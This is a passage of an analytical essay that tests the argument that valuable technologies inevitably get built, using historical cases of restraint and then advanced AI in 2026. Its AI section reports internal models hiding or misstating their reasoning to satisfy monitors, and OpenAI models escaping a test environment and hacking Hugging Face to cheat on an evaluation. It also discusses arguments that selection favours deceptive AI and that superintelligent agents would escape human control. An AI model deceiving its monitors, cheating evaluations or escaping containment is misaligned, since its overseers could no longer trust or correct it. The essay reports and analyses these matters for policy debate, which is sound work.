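The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official sponsors, but it began to expand its own programme at about the time it signed, under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people and produced anthrax and smallpox by the ton. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western intelligence agencies learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris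 Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* names this programme as the best example of a government doing in secret what others would condemn. It is clear evidence for premise 5, because a capable actor wanted the technology and a treaty without inspections did not stop it. Some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the American renunciation was a trick, a mistaken belief about a rival like the one that drove the missile race. But the programme is poor evidence for premises 3 and 4. The Soviet Union took no territory and won no concessions with its biological weapons, partly because a secret weapon can't deter anyone. The United States did not restart its own programme even after it learned of the Soviet one.

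### Cloning and editing human embryos

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, after 277 attempts. Many people expected a cloned child within a few years. A company called Clonaid claimed one in 2002 but never produced any evidence, and no case has been confirmed since. Dozens of countries banned cloning people, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against it.

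Animal cloning, by contrast, became a business. Customers pay for copies of dogs and horses, and in 2016 the Argentine polo player Adolfo Cambiaso won a major final riding six clones of the same mare. So breeders adopted cloning where it was legal and the buyer could expect to gain from it.

Few people have a strong reason to want a human clone, and the danger to the child is severe. When Chinese scientists first cloned monkeys by Dolly's method, in 2018, they used 21 surrogate mothers for the cells that worked best and got two healthy infants. Human cloning has probably never been feasible at a risk ordinary parents would accept, so this case may be a failure of premises 1 and 2 more than of premise 5.

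In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. The edit had little medical purpose, since clinics can already wash an infected father's sperm to keep him from passing on the virus.

Companies have since become interested in embryo editing. In 2025 the San Francisco start-up Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether it could be made safe, from backers including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Two other American firms, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, announced similar aims. Since the end of 2015, a clause in American spending laws has stopped regulators from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and some of these companies had reportedly looked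 at working abroad. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

Under the replacement model, a government would have little reason to hurry. Suppose a country edits 10% of its newborns and each becomes 20% more productive as an adult. The edits don't affect output for about twenty years. After that, if people work for forty years, the edited share of the workforce grows by 0.25 percentage points a year, and output grows by an extra 0.05% a year. At that rate, replacement would take thousands of years. This strongly supports Barnett and colleagues' view that such technologies bring benefits too slowly to drive a race between countries.

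It explains little about companies, though, because a clinic gets paid when the parents sign up, however long the child takes to grow up. The availability of a substitute better explains the weak demand. Several firms already sell genetic screening, which lets parents choose among their embryos. If screening satisfies most customers, embryo editing could stay rare without any ban.

### Solar geoengineering and mirror life

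Some technologies, such as solar geoengineering, could still be either held back or used. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely with particles that aircraft release in the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect, so there is little doubt that it would lower temperatures. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. Many governments could afford that on their own, which makes solar geoengineering a natural case of the unilateralist's curse.

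Yet nobody has tried it on a scale that would change the climate. For decades most climate scientists avoided the subject. AI Impacts reports that the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in the two years after the editor of a leading journal broke the taboo. Environmental and Indigenous groups then opposed the outdoor experiments. In March 2024, after years of delay, Harvard researchers gave up their plan for a small balloon test. Opponents often point out that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but it is hard to show this without experiments.

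The restraint has weakened since. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that includes small outdoor trials, and the start-up Stardust Solutions raised $60 million to develop reflective particles that it hopes to sell to governments. Opposition has also grown. Florida banned such activities in 2025, following Tennessee. After another start-up released balloons in Mexico, the Mexican government said in 2023 that it would ban them too.

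Mirror life is further off. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same version of each basic type. A mirror bacterium would be made of the reversed versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that it could spread with few natural enemies. They thought building one would take at least a decade and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium.

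The would-be builders of a living mirror cell held back before it was feasible, which is unusual. Holding back was easy, though, because chemists can make mirror molecules for drugs without such a cell, and a bacterium that endangered everyone would give its maker no advantage. A better test will come if the work gets so cheap that hundreds of laboratories could do it, since a single reckless group could then build the cell even if all the others held back.

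### Three shorter cases

In July 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. At the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work with precautions, and American guidelines followed in 1976. Bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978. The technology offered a quick and valuable advantage, and restraint lasted for months or, for the riskiest experiments, a few years. This was not a failed ban, because the scientists had asked only for time to assess the danger.

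Politics and cost held back nuclear power in some countries, while France kept building plants. Italy banned nuclear power after a referendum, and AI Impacts says safety rules raised construction costs in the United States tenfold.

Grace's most striking example is the vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that causes sore throats and sometimes fatal heart disease. American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s because an early trial had raised fears that a vaccine might trigger rheumatic fever. They kept the ban even though the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year. But the ban applied only in the United States. No other country produced a vaccine while it was in force, and no one has brought one to market since. Most of the deaths are in poor countries, and penicillin treats the infection cheaply, so drug companies had little to gain. The ban probably explains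 less of the delay than its length suggests.

### The cases compared

| Case | Did an able actor want it? | Quick advantage over rivals? | Good substitute? | What restrained it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, first builder | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing | Built in 1945 |
| Nuclear weapons, later builders | Yes, at least 16 more | Often | An ally's protection, for some | Guarantees, export controls, force, norms | Nine countries have them |
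| Biological weapons, United States | Yes, until 1969 | Doubtful | Nuclear weapons | Its own decision, then a treaty | Stopped |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | Yes | Doubtful | Nuclear weapons | Treaty without inspections | Built in secret |
| Human cloning | Hardly anyone | No | Fertility treatment | Danger, law, disgust | No confirmed case |
| Embryo editing | A few scientists and firms | For firms, perhaps | Screening, for many parents | Law, danger, professional norms | Three known children, then delay |
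| Solar geoengineering | Unclear | Quick, but shared with rivals | Only dearer ones | Opposition, fear of side effects | Not used at scale |
| Mirror life | A few laboratories, until 2024 | No | Mirror molecules | The scientists themselves | Not yet feasible |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes | No | Voluntary pause, guidelines | Delayed briefly |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Small | Yes | Regulation, votes, cost | Limited in some countries |
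| Strep A vaccine | Weakly | No | Penicillin, in part | American trial ban, poor market | Delayed for decades |

The first nuclear weapon and recombinant DNA are the only two cases with a clear yes in the third column and a clear no in the fourth. Somebody built each technology within a few years, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, but two cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Substitutes and slow pay-offs

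Their reply works well for nuclear power and human cloning. It also works for American germ weapons, which a country with a nuclear arsenal could easily do without. Most entries on Grace's list do not show anyone turning down a large advantage over rivals, so the list is weaker evidence than it looks.

What happened after the first countries built nuclear weapons is harder to explain with the race argument, because about two thirds of the countries able to build the bomb didn't. Barnett and colleagues could answer that an American guarantee of protection was a substitute, which is reasonable for West Germany or Japan. But if a promise can be a substitute, governments can deliberately make such promises to keep other countries from building a weapon. The answer also doesn't fit Argentina and Brazil, since no nuclear power protected either from the other. They wound down their rival programmes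 and in 1991 set up an agency to inspect each other's facilities. Most likely, each wanted the bomb mainly in case the other got it, as in a trust dilemma.

Solar geoengineering doesn't fit either half of the reply. It would work within months to years, and the alternatives cost much more. But it gives no country a *relative* advantage, because a country that cooled the planet would cool it for its rivals too. AI Impacts' third example, deliberately infecting volunteers to test a vaccine, is similar. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value lost by not doing this for COVID-19 at $1–10 trillion, but a drug company would have captured only a small fraction of that, while taking all the blame if a volunteer died. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about who would profit the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. So economic forces may be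 stronger than Grace thinks, because in several of her cases nobody was in a position to capture the large benefit.

Another problem for the reply is that people can create or destroy substitutes. A technology normally gets cheaper as more of it is built. AI Impacts argues that nuclear power stopped getting cheaper around 1970, when regulation and public opposition cut the number of new plants and the chance to learn from them. If so, coal and gas were good substitutes partly because nuclear power was held back. Drago gives the example of solar and wind power, which governments turned into substitutes for fossil fuels by subsidising them until they could compete. Someone who wants to hold back a technology may therefore do better to fund an alternative than to campaign for a ban.

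Drago thinks no case could refute Barnett and colleagues, because they judge how useful a technology is by whether somebody built it. But one could define a "quick, overwhelming" advantage beforehand, for example as a 5% growth advantage over the best substitute within ten years. A technology would then count against their claim if it met the definition and nobody able to build it did so for thirty years.

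The advantage of a technology nobody has built is hard to measure because forecasts are the only evidence, and they tend to be too optimistic. Experts who thought nuclear weapons overwhelmingly useful expected most countries capable of building them to do so, but most did not. This refutes the claim that every capable country builds such a weapon, but not the claim that at least one does.

### Errors in the tally

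We can't use these cases to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because people chose them for being interesting. Maas's longlist has this limitation, as do the lists of multiple discoveries. Nuclear weapons are the only case with a reasonable count of the countries that could have built them, and even those countries did not decide independently, since many were responding to the same treaty and the same two superpowers.

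Abandoned ideas also leave few traces. In Verfassungsblog, Maas points out that people remember failed arms control but pay little attention to weapons that nobody built, so they underestimate restraint. They may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. For example, English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Without a record of that belief, people could easily assume that the machinery was at fault.

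But it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overcount cases of restraint, for example by including machines that simply performed poorly. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car to the idea that petrol engines were more masculine, although the weight and short range of the car's batteries would explain much of it. He also lists a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which historians of Japan dispute.

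The strength of this evidence also depends on how long a technology has been feasible. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone clones a human being. The chance that nobody would have done so in the 29 years since Dolly's announcement is only about 5%, so the absence of a clone would be good evidence that the yearly chance is lower than 10%. If the yearly chance were 3%, the chance of no clone would be 41%, so the absence would be only weak evidence against that rate. If human cloning became feasible only when monkeys were cloned in 2018, the figures rise to 43% and 78%. For mirror life, two years without an attempt are no evidence, since nobody could have succeeded yet.

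Secret programmes make restraint look more common than it is. In 1985, this table would probably have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, with only rumours about Sverdlovsk to suggest otherwise. It would have listed South Africa as a country that had only considered the bomb, because the government did not reveal its six weapons until 1993. The error is larger for technologies that are easier to hide. Enriching uranium takes a large plant and equipment that exporters watch, while a germ weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory. A cloned child would look like any other, and the parents would have good reason to keep the cloning secret.

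## Applying the checks to advanced AI

People now make the race argument most often about advanced AI, meaning AI that could replace most human labour or exceed human ability in nearly every field. The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives a more exact test in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). A system passes if it matches or exceeds the most capable people in autonomy, generality and intelligence at the same time. A program that plays only Go fails because it is not general, even if it is superhuman at Go. Aguirre expected dangerously powerful systems within years rather than decades, so the end of 2036 is a fair deadline for the forecast.

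### The builders and what they want

By early December 2026 nobody was known to have built such a system. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios news article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the two companies' internal models had not yet far surpassed people in virtually every field. But recent breakthroughs had shocked the companies' researchers, according to more than two dozen sources. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of the company's AI model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

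Mathematics can be done on a computer and checked by others, but much paid work is physical. Nurses lift patients and roofers climb ladders, so replacing most human labour also requires cheap, reliable robots, which a proof in number theory gives no evidence about.

Progress could speed up greatly if AI took over AI research. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote on 30 November that no AI could yet create the next model by itself, but that one might soon. Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, which evaluates AI systems, had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the details could speed up other developers, so it evidently thinks its methods are worth keeping from rivals.

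Few developers could plausibly build advanced AI first, and the most likely ones are American companies, which are all subject to one government. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the best public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65 on one widely used index of AI ability, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Computing power is probably the scarcest input, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much of it as the Chinese ones.

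Some builders say openly that they want full automation. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by recruiting engineers to speed it up. Others have more mixed motives. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September thinks companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026). Either motive is enough for premise 2.

It is harder to tell what governments want, partly because the vocabulary has changed. According to the White House, the United States and China agreed in September to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November Trump said that the United States was proud to lead the world in superintelligence (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). He may have meant today's products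 as much as machines that outthink people. Both governments clearly want to lead in AI, but it is less clear that either wants a system that would pass Aguirre's test.

### Full automation against tools

Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will at first mostly assist human workers, but argue that AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete it. For example, a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, so the number of clean rooms depends on the number of cleaners, but a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same applies to virtually every job, so firms that keep human workers will struggle, and nations that refuse AI will quickly fall far behind.

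A little arithmetic supports them. Suppose a machine works 100 times as fast as a person, but people still have to do a share *h* of each job. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/100)

If machines alone do a job 100 times as fast as people, the job goes about 50 times as fast when people do 1% of it, and about 9 times as fast when they do 10%. As machines improve, a small human share slows the job more, compared with using machines alone.

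But human checks may be worth the delay if they catch errors. If one automated job in a thousand goes wrong and costs as much as ten thousand jobs earn, a firm without those checks will go bankrupt however fast it works. So the advantage of full automation depends on how reliable the machines are and who pays for their mistakes. A strict liability law could keep people in many jobs for a long time, though it would not bind a foreign army.

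Drago thinks AI that assists people could stay competitive. He expects people whose jobs are at risk to pay for tools that keep them in work. These customers outnumber the firms trying to automate, so the makers of these tools would get more feedback and improve them faster, much as solar panels became cheaper with scale. He also proposes systems that are superhuman in only one field, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

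Part of Drago's evidence is now dated. In 2025 he cited the unreliability of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. By August 2026 Anthropic was using two of its strongest models heavily for coding and other agentic work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Drago also sees a danger in waiting, because people who have already lost their wages can't buy tools.

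Aguirre similarly recommends "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of his three properties. He thinks humanity would lose surprisingly little by stopping there, although cures for some diseases would come later. This contradicts Barnett and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because people could be almost as well off with tools even if each firm that used only tools lost business to fully automated rivals. Premise 3 depends on how those firms would fare against their rivals.

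The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks extended the reasoning to AI systems themselves in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Selection requires variation, inheritance of traits, and differences in how well variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three conditions, because developers make many models, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that perform badly. Firms undergo selection too, since a firm that lets AI make its decisions can undercut one that waits for a manager. He expects selection to favour AI systems that gain influence, including by deception where that works, even if nobody wants this outcome.

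Buyers can select against a dangerous trait only if they can detect it. Farmers choose which cattle to breed and remain in control of them, but they can usually tell whether a bull is dangerous. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest for traits that improve measured performance and are hard to detect, and weak for obvious faults, which lose customers.

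### Who would hold the power

Premise 3 assumes that whoever owns a technology controls it. In a later essay, *Control Inversion*, Aguirre disputes this for superintelligent agents, arguing that they "would absorb power, not grant it." One reason he gives is that they could run hundreds of times faster than people. Even at 100 times human speed, a system reviewed once a day would do more than three months of human work between reviews. The overseer could slow the system down, but would then lose the advantage of its speed. Trusting the system instead would mean losing control of it.

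If Aguirre is right, premise 3 is false for the builder. It would gain an advantage over its rivals for a while and then lose along with them, as in Moravec's forecast. But this would hold builders back only if they, or someone able to stop them, believed it.

The evidence so far is mixed. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. So developers do not fully control even their present systems. But cheating on a test is far from taking power, and the incident doesn't show that better methods of control are impossible. Amodei holds that the risks depend heavily on the builders' choices and could be very small if they choose well. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing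 the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The disagreement is about whether control will improve as fast as the systems do, and Mills's sources thought it was falling further behind.

People could also lose power without any machine disobeying. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, observes that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed human participation. Employers needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needed human writers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. The effects reinforce one another. A firm that earns its money with AI can lobby for rules that suit AI, and a government that taxes such firms depends less on its voters.

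In this account replacement proceeds much as premise 4 predicts, but the people inside the winning states and firms are among those replaced. To illustrate this with the replacement model, suppose people do 90% of an economy's work and AI does 10%, and the work AI does grows 28% a year faster than the work people do. After ten years people do about 35% of the work, and after twenty about 3%. They may still be doing as much work as before, or more, while their share falls.

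People could have a share of income or power without doing a share of the work, by owning the machines or voting themselves part of the proceeds. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work and still receive a good deal, but they are weak evidence about a state that depends on nobody's work, because the states they vote in depend on the work of their children. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, and Drago both compare the danger to that in countries rich in natural resources, where governments can often neglect their citizens. Drago also quotes an earlier estimate by Barnett, who favours full automation, that wages have roughly a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within twenty years. Barnett and colleagues expect redistribution to make up for lost wages.

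### How quickly others would get it

The clearest figures on diffusion are for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how much earlier a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score.

| Model | Developer's country | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
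|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 days | 177 days |

Earlier flagship models mostly came out two to six months behind. These lags are very short, since even the internet took countries an average of six years to adopt. But they probably understate the real lead, because Raschka could not count companies' unreleased models.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the leaders. One way to follow is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk says Alibaba ran a campaign of 151 million exchanges to collect such outputs, though several Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation. Followers also save money by waiting, because the training data that leaders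 pay a premium for often becomes much cheaper within months.

The United States is trying to slow the spread. On 16 November 2026 it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind. American companies have also begun to hide their models' reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%. Tom's Hardware reports that these obstacles together could widen the lag to nine months. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times say more curbs will only push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the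 Chinese company Huawei.

Better algorithms weaken chip controls because they reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that he attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms and not just to more computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two thirds a year, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's chips could match the leader's present model in about two and a half years, without getting new chips or copying anything except the algorithms. Keeping the algorithms secret would lengthen that time.

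A lead of months gives little advantage at ordinary rates of growth. To double in size relative to an equal rival during a seven-month lead, a country would have to outgrow the rival at a rate of about 120% a year, or about 280% if the lead were three months. China's rise required a growth advantage of 5% a year. A short lead could therefore be decisive only if AI caused explosive growth, if it let the leader disable its rival's projects, or if AI research by AI systems widened the lead before the rival could respond.

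An advantage in chips may matter for longer than a lead in model quality. A country with a sixteenth of its rival's computing power could run about a sixteenth as many copies of the same model. If those copies did most of the country's work, its economy would be correspondingly smaller, even after its models had caught up in quality.

### Whether the rivals have reason to race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. A state would race because it expects decisive military power, but a rival with the same expectation would have reason to attack before the leader finished. A system that powerful might also escape control, or let whoever commanded it override courts and voters at home. Because of these dangers, they call the race a trust dilemma, which the United States and China could resolve if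 each could verify that the other was holding back.

Official statements accept some of the danger but not the conclusion. In May 2026 Beijing confirmed plans for a formal dialogue with the United States on AI governance (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*). In September the two governments agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious incidents. They also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (UA.News, *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

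In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. Domestic law can't resolve this case, since an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. But no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and Bessent said the two countries would keep competing for supremacy. Around the same time, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

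None of these steps limits what either country may build. They would make sense in either a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma, because even two states that intend to race gain from a telephone line that keeps an accident from becoming a war. An offer to limit training in return for inspections would be much better evidence that Katzke and Futerman have described the two governments' preferences correctly. Whether their argument holds also depends on how likely a disaster is and how much a sole builder would gain, as Grace's payoff table showed, and the governments may well disagree with Katzke and Futerman about both.

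Competition between American companies is easier to observe. In early 2026 the Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over safety limits. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). In August OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyberattack abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause its own most capable models if it followed its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by early September OpenAI was promising a broad release of Astra soon, but would at first limit the most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers.

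The companies have also begun to discuss holding back together. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits. Each developer would promise not to pass a given limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming shared measures and publishing the company's own figures, which rivals who want only to win don't usually share.

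Kaplan also points out that this measure leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit based on loss alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

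A common argument against slowing down is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk argues that this is less likely than people think, because Chinese developers rely partly on American models to advance. If American companies held their models back for six more months before release, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to learn from them. ChinaTalk's argument works less well for a complete halt than for a slowdown, because Chinese developers would probably catch up within about a year of a halt and then continue at their own slower pace.

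### Restraint in 2026

Some of the people best placed to judge the technology have doubts about continuing to develop it. Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

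But a company can hold back a model's release and still build and use it. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which it used heavily for its own coding and for generating data. For the race argument, a company that uses a model in this way already has it. If the strongest models stay inside the companies, the technology may spread more slowly while building continues, which would lengthen the first builders' lead.

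Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into stronger ones. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can verify the delay or the waiting period, and that the company kept releasing products. Both objections are fair, though Anthropic also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Amodei says that an earlier decision to hold back a model called Mythos from February to June probably lost the company much of its lead of several months. If so, Anthropic voluntarily gave up some of its advantage over competitors, but only for months.

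Governments could do more to restrict advanced AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November article in Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law, and Trump's position makes him unlikely to sign it. If it passed, it would stop the developers most likely to build superintelligence first, but Chinese developers could continue.

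Aguirre has a plan for that problem. The United States would first order a pause on training above 10²⁷ operations, covering any company that operates there or uses American chips. It would then require makers of AI chips to build in a control that would let large clusters run only with regular permission from a remote authority. Next, the countries that make advanced chips would set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, and deny the best hardware to countries that stayed out. The plan relies on chips the way nuclear controls rely on enriched uranium and plutonium.

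The weak point in Aguirre's proposal is the level of the computing limit. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of it, so it would not have stopped them. He anticipates this and would let the agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. But each lower limit would cover more companies and more ordinary computing, and the agency would need to know about algorithms that developers keep secret. Controls on bomb materials did not face this problem, because the uranium needed for a bomb did not fall tenfold every few years. Chip controls may therefore delay advanced AI by years more reliably than by decades.

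### Replies to inevitability

Aguirre calls the inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate." Drago argues something similar from the history of AI. Google chose to publish the research behind today's language models, though keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return, and it released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago infers that these choices brought general AI decades closer.

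Barnett and colleagues can accept all of this. If different choices would have delayed AI by decades, its timing was open, but somebody might still have built it later. They can also answer Drago's charge that people who really believed in inevitability would not need to recruit engineers, because they say the choice is between hastening automation and waiting for others to do it. But if the timing is open, their position is weaker than their title suggests, because a delay of decades could change which governments and laws are in place when the technology arrives.

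Keller, who accepts much of technological determinism, argues that how the world reaches full automation could matter a great deal even if nobody can prevent it. Keller compares this to the end of the British Empire. The United States, Canada and India were all going to become independent, but Canada did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

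Kulveit objects that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's present inability to act together as permanent. He concedes that humanity is not very coordinated today, but thinks it could come to act intentionally and would then be able to choose which technologies to develop. He sees a race between people building tools for coordination and people building AI that makes human labour worthless.

AI is moving faster than efforts to coordinate its use. Models improve within months, while the United States and China took from May to November to reach an unwritten understanding about one military use. Coordination tools may also help companies and armies compete. Kulveit's reply shows that premise 5 is a fact about present institutions, which could change, but it gives little reason to think they will change in time.

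### A verdict on each premise

These judgements cover the ten years to the end of 2036.

| Premise | Verdict | How sure | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | Probably true of AI that exceeds people at work done on computers. Open for most human labour | Fairly sure of the first, unsure of the second | Several years with little progress, or cheap robots that can do most manual jobs |
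| 2. An able builder wants it | True of several American companies. Less clear of either government | Very sure | Leading companies stopping training, not just releases |
| 3. Relative advantage | True of those who adopt AI over those who refuse it. Small for the first builder over close rivals, unless growth is explosive. False if the builder loses control | Fairly sure of the first two, very unsure about control | Proven methods of controlling stronger systems, or repeated failures |
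| 4. Replacement | Likely among firms. Slow among countries at ordinary growth rates. People may lose their place even in the winning countries | Moderately sure about firms, unsure about the rest | A growth advantage far above 5% a year, or laws that protect people's income and influence |
| 5. Nobody can and will stop it | True in December 2026, because the governments that could stop it together are unwilling. May not stay true | Fairly sure for the next two years, unsure for ten | A serious accident, an American ban, or an inspected agreement between the United States and China |
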